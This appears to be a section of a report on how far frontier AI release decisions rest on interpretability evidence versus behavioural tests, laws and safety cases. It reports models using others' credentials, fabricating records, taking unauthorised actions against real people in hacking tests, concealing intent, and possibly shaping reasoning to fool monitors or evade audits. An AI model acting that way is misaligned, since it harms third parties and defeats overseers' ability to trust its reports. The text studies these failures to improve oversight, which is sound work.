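No developer has published a release decision based on a constraint derived from a mechanistic model. Anthropic comes closest, but its evidence from inside the model supports only one part of an argument that also depends on behavioural tests, monitoring and limits on the model's abilities.

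OpenAI's published reasoning depends even less on internals. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after finding that it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI pointed to stronger safeguards. Infobae lists three ways in which OpenAI measures alignment, all of which examine what the model does or writes: fixed tests, observation during training and use, and auditing agents that use large amounts of computation to search for failures. The auditing agents found models that had used other people's credentials and fabricated records.

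Behaviour has also prompted the clearest recent change in a risk rating. In June, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. AISI then gave the model a simulated hacking challenge with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The June finding correctly warned of this kind of failure but gave no bound on how often or where it would occur.

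After this and similar incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It still released Mythos 5.1, though it acknowledged in the system card that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, had caught the recent cases.

### What laws and codes ask for

Developers have no general legal duty to supply evidence from a model's internals. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and gives examples such as benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. It also lists techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour as one possible safety measure. A developer could therefore use a constraint derived from a mechanistic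 model, but no developer has to produce one.

AI companies' own frameworks ask for a reasoned argument that a model is safe, called a safety case, but this argument can rest entirely on behavioural evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes making how well a company understands its model a separate part of the decision. The company would then have to state how much of the relevant mechanism it could explain, even if the model had passed every test.

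### Whether to rely on internal evidence now

The best reason to use internal evidence before it can support guarantees is that the alternatives are getting weaker. A model's written reasoning is useful to auditors only while it reflects what drives the model's choices. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained both Mythos and Opus 4.7 against their written reasoning, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. Activations are a second source of evidence, and in the cases above they revealed concealment that the text did not.

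People may mistake a clean internal audit for proof that there was nothing to find. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. Verbalisers can produce a fluent description that doesn't match the model's computation. Auditors treat a description as stronger evidence when the same idea recurs at many tokens, but a tool with a systematic bias could make the same mistake at every token. Outsiders can seldom check such findings because they don't have the weights. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on internal frameworks and proprietary methods, though it noted that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google in some respects.

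Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to argue that a finished system is safe because its developers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers justify an engine by the decisions they made throughout its design, as well as by test flights that didn't crash. A safety case written only at the end risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Adding interpretability results would change that only if a bad result could stop the release.

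A developer could guard against this by stating beforehand which internal findings would delay a release, and by measuring how often its audit detects planted flaws. Redwood Research proposes a complementary test of how well a model can recognise an audit and evade it when it tries. If the model can do both, a clean audit is weak evidence, whether the auditors read the model's outputs or activations. Activation-based audits may be harder to evade, but developers would have to test that against models trained to evade them.
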